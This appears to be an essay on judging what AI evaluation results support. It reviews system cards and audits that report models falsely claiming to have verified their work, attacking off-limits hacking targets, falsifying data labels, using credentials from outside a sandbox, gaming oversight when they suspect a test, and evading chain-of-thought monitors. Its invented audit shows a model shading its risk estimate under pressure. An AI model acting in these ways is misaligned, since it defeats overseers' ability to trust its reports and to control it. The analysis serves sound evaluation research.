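OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test called Coding Deception. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to elicit dishonesty and counted how often a model's final response contained a misleading statement, such as a false report that it had verified its work. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements about four times as often as Astra. The result supports a claim about false reports, but "deception" also implies an attempt to mislead. The count can't establish that, because a model may lose track of what it has done.

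In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that was off limits. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol substantially attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to stress that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

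Observing no failures also only puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the evaluator can rule out only rates above 3/n with about 95% confidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. This result rules out a rate above about 0.015%, but only for similar prompts.

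Apollo said that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned, given only three days of testing and how often Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in an evaluation. This possibility appeared in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

Other evaluators limit their claims by naming the question they tried to answer. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so. METR said it had not tried to assess the model's alignment and disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

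Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 uses similarly limited wording about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." This is a claim about the results of a search, so its value depends on how thorough the search was. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says the model achieved its best scores yet on an audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios, but adds that its alignment testing still has limits.

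### Claims from reasoning text

OpenAI also looks for *verbalized metagaming*, in which a model's chain of thought discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI calls it *oversight gaming* if the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, classifies the chain of thought. OpenAI notes that this classification is "necessarily not causal", since it depends on interpreting the text. To test for causation, an evaluator could remove the cues that led the model to suspect a test and see whether its behavior changed.

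Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, so the choice of monitor adds some uncertainty. Having people or another company's model classify a sample of the transcripts would show how much the results depend on the monitor.

Excluding transcripts in which a model shows awareness of being evaluated only partly controls for that awareness. OpenAI simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have handled 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, but Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated more often, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8%. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This suggests that stated awareness doesn't explain the difference, but it can't rule out that unstated awareness does.

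Even when a model writes that its surroundings are fake, the statement is hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulated hacking exercises, and that it often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are simulated, the results are weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking forbidden actions. AISI was still running experiments on whether the suspicion affected Astra's behavior.

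Reasoning text may also be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has lower *monitorability* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that monitors are less able to detect its misbehavior. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, which is also less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI adds that Astra violated restrictions less often overall, and that the evidence that it could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that don't rely on the chain of thought. A chain of thought that shows no sign of a hidden motive is therefore weaker evidence that the model has none in Astra's case than in GPT-5.6 Sol's.

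### Claims from internal analysis and overall judgment

Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic searched Claude Mythos's activations for signs that the model had recognized a test without saying so, then suppressed those signs to see whether its behavior changed. Because Anthropic intervened on the activations, the results can support a causal claim that reading the chain of thought can't, provided that suppressing random directions doesn't have the same effect.

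The problem has become more pressing with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But its outputs also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict, and that the company also draws on training logs, internal transcripts, outside testers and interpretability research.

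Developers then combine such evidence into a judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it very unlikely that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. The report supports this with four narrower claims, grading two as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". A conclusion can reasonably be stronger than any of its supports if the supports are independent. For example, if four independent pieces of evidence each halved the odds of misalignment, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth. But the combined evidence would be less convincing if the supports shared a weakness. Anthropic lists one possible shared weakness, that models recognize evaluations more often than it thinks.

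An evaluator may also change a verdict because it has become less sure. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, attributing the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Stating the reason makes readers less likely to mistake the change for a finding that the new model was worse.

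### "Belief", "knowledge" and "confidence" in research papers

Researchers often use mental terms as names for measurements. Ren and colleagues use "belief" to mean consistent answers to neutral questions, Smolin and Wilder use it to mean a value inferred from many answers, and Mondal and colleagues use it to mean word probabilities. A model could therefore have a belief by one definition and lack it by another.

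The word "know" can mislead in a similar way. The title *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* suggests that models have access to their own knowledge. Kauk describes the finding more narrowly, as models being able to predict to some degree which questions they will answer correctly, which leaves open how they do it.

Kauk is less careful elsewhere. He writes that models acknowledge more tail risk when they reason for longer. The survey found that the upper bounds of their intervals were 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum reasoning than at medium. "Stated higher upper bounds" would be more accurate, because "acknowledge" implies that the models recognized a real risk. He also describes varying the wording and language as a test of how firmly models hold their position, but that would test whether their answers are stable across prompts, not the weight that Li and colleagues measured.

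Evaluators can also use technical terms for confidence loosely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's assessment that Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". In the quoted passage, Anthropic describes the model overestimating how original small changes to existing research are. Anthropic doesn't compare stated probabilities with outcomes there, so "overestimates novelty" would be clearer.

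A writer can catch many of these problems by replacing the mental term with the measurement and rereading the conclusion. For example, "The model knows the evidence is weak" becomes "a classifier trained on the model's activations predicts the evidence grade better than chance". If the conclusion no longer seems to follow, it relied on something the mental term implied but the experiment had not shown.

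### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator gives Model M six documents about a fictional water utility and asks how likely a cyberattack is to interrupt the water supply within a year. The model's estimate is 12%, with "high confidence". Its rationale is that most of the risk comes from attackers stealing a contractor's password, and it cites a security test, the utility's contractor policy and a report on attacks in the region.

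From this one reply, the evaluator can report only what the model said. Before going further, the evaluator sets up a record that contains:

- the exact model version, the company running it and the date of each run
- the full prompt, including any system instructions, and the documents in order
- the temperature, reasoning setting, output limit and available tools
- the number of runs, including failed ones, and every raw reply
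- the planned comparisons, written down before the evaluator sees any results.

Which company runs a model matters because several companies may host the same model. In Kauk's survey, for example, 60 of the 241 models had valid answers from more than one provider.

**Repetition.** The evaluator asks the question 20 times and gets a mean of 12.0% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Three rewordings, each run 20 times, give means between 11.4% and 12.8%. The evaluator can report that the model consistently states about 12% when given this dossier, at least for these four wordings of the question.

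Next, the evaluator replaces one document at a time with irrelevant text of the same length and again runs each version 20 times. If the standard deviation stays at 2 points, the standard error of each difference is about 0.6 points.

| Document replaced | Did the model cite it? | Mean estimate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.0% | – |
| Security test | Yes | 8.1% | −3.9 |
| Contractor policy | Yes | 10.2% | −1.8 |
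| Regional report | Yes | 11.8% | −0.2 |
| Insurer's letter | No | 7.0% | −5.0 |

The insurer's letter, which the model never mentions, puts the annual risk at 11%. When the evaluator changes that figure to 25%, the model's mean estimate rises to 19.4%. The evaluator can report that the estimate depends on the security test, the contractor policy and the insurer's figure, which the model did not cite. The evaluator finds no effect from the regional report, which may be redundant.

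To test the model's explanation that contractor access is the main pathway, the evaluator adds a memo stating that the utility has permanently disabled it. If the explanation were right, the estimate should fall from 12% to below 6%, but it falls only to 10.9%. Without the insurer's letter, the same memo lowers the estimate from 7.0% to 3.1%. So the model can take the pathway into account, but it largely fails to do so when the dossier supplies a ready-made figure. The evaluator can report that the stated pathway explains little of the original 12%.

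**Confidence.** The evaluator then gives the model dossiers on 200 real utilities for which it states risks between 8% and 16%, averaging 12%. The outcomes are known but occurred after the model's training data ended. Attacks interrupted the supply in 38 cases (19%), so the model's estimates for cases like these are too low on average. The model expressed high confidence in 150 cases, of which 29 (19.3%) had an interruption, and medium confidence in the other 50, of which 9 (18%) did. The evaluator can report finding no sign that the high-confidence estimates are more accurate, though 50 cases are too few to rule out a modest difference.

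To test the model's choices, the evaluator asks in new conversations whether the utility should pay for a precaution, without asking for a probability. The evaluator varies the costs to change the threshold of risk above which the precaution is worthwhile. In 20 runs at each threshold, the model recommends the precaution 20 times at 5%, 16 times at 10%, 5 times at 15% and once at 25%. The evaluator can report that the model's advice fits a risk of roughly 10% to 15%, assuming the model weighs the costs as instructed.

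When the user adds that the utility's board is hoping for a figure below 5%, the mean estimate falls to 6.4%, but the model still recommends the precaution in 15 of 20 runs of the same conversations at the 10% threshold. An adviser who believed the risk was 6.4% should usually have recommended against it. The evaluator can report that the pressure changed the stated number much more than the advice. This is some evidence of misreporting, but the model may instead have learned to recommend precautions whatever number it has given.

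**Activations.** Model M's weights are public, so the evaluator uses other dossiers to find a direction in its activations that goes with higher estimates. Steering along this direction raises the stated risk from 12.0% to 18.2%, while random directions of the same size change it by less than 1 point. But at the 15% threshold, the model recommends the precaution in 6 of 20 runs, up from 5 without steering. The evaluator can report that the direction influences the model's stated estimate. An internal belief about the risk should also influence the model's advice, and the evaluator found no sign that this direction does.

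The summary could then read: *Given this dossier, Model M's stated risk was consistently about 12%, and its advice fit a risk of 10% to 15%. The estimate relied heavily on an insurer's figure that the model did not cite. On similar past cases, its estimates were too low.* The evidence would not support saying that the model is highly confident in a 12% risk because of contractor passwords.

### Matching claims to evidence

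The table applies the same approach to evidence about any stated estimate. The claims in the middle column hold only for the model version, prompts and kinds of case that the evaluator tested.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | The model stated this estimate | It would state it again |
| Repeated and reworded questions | The estimate is stable across these prompts | The estimate is correct or expresses a belief |
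| Removing or changing supplied evidence | The estimate depends on that material | The model gives the material the right weight |
| Adding the same new evidence after two different prompts | One estimate is easier to move than the other | Either estimate moves by the right amount |
| Stated confidence compared with outcomes | The confidence is well or poorly calibrated | The model is honest about its uncertainty |
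| A rationale on its own | The model offers these reasons | These reasons produced the estimate |
| Editing the chain of thought | The estimate depends on the edited text | The text mentions every influence |
| Choices and bets | The model acts as if the probability is in a certain range | An internal state with that value causes the choices |
| A probe that beats a text-only baseline | The activations contain information beyond the wording | The model uses or believes that information |
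| Steering that beats random directions | The steered activations influence this output | They guide the model's other behavior |
| Different answers under pressure | The pressure changed the report | The model lied |

### Conflicting checks and limited access

When checks conflict, the evaluator should report the conflict, because averaging the results into one score would hide it. In the example, credit for stable answers and consistent advice could offset the failed test of the main pathway, and readers would not learn that the model's explanation was misleading.

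If an estimate and a choice from separate conversations disagree, the evaluator should first repeat both and ask for them together, since some conflicts disappear when checked this way. If the conflict remains, the evaluator can make a weaker claim. Steering failed to change Model M's advice, which counts against a claim about an internal belief, but the evaluator can still say that the advice fits a risk of 10% to 15%. If the advice had fit a risk of 40% instead, the evaluator could still report the model's stated estimate, but could not say that the model acts on it.

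Many evaluators can only send a model text and read its replies. They can still run every check in the example except steering, though testing the chain of thought requires being able to see and edit it. They should list the checks they couldn't run and make no claim about the model's internal state. Asking the model how it arrived at 12% can't replace steering, because the answer is another rationale that the evaluator would have to test in the same way as the first.
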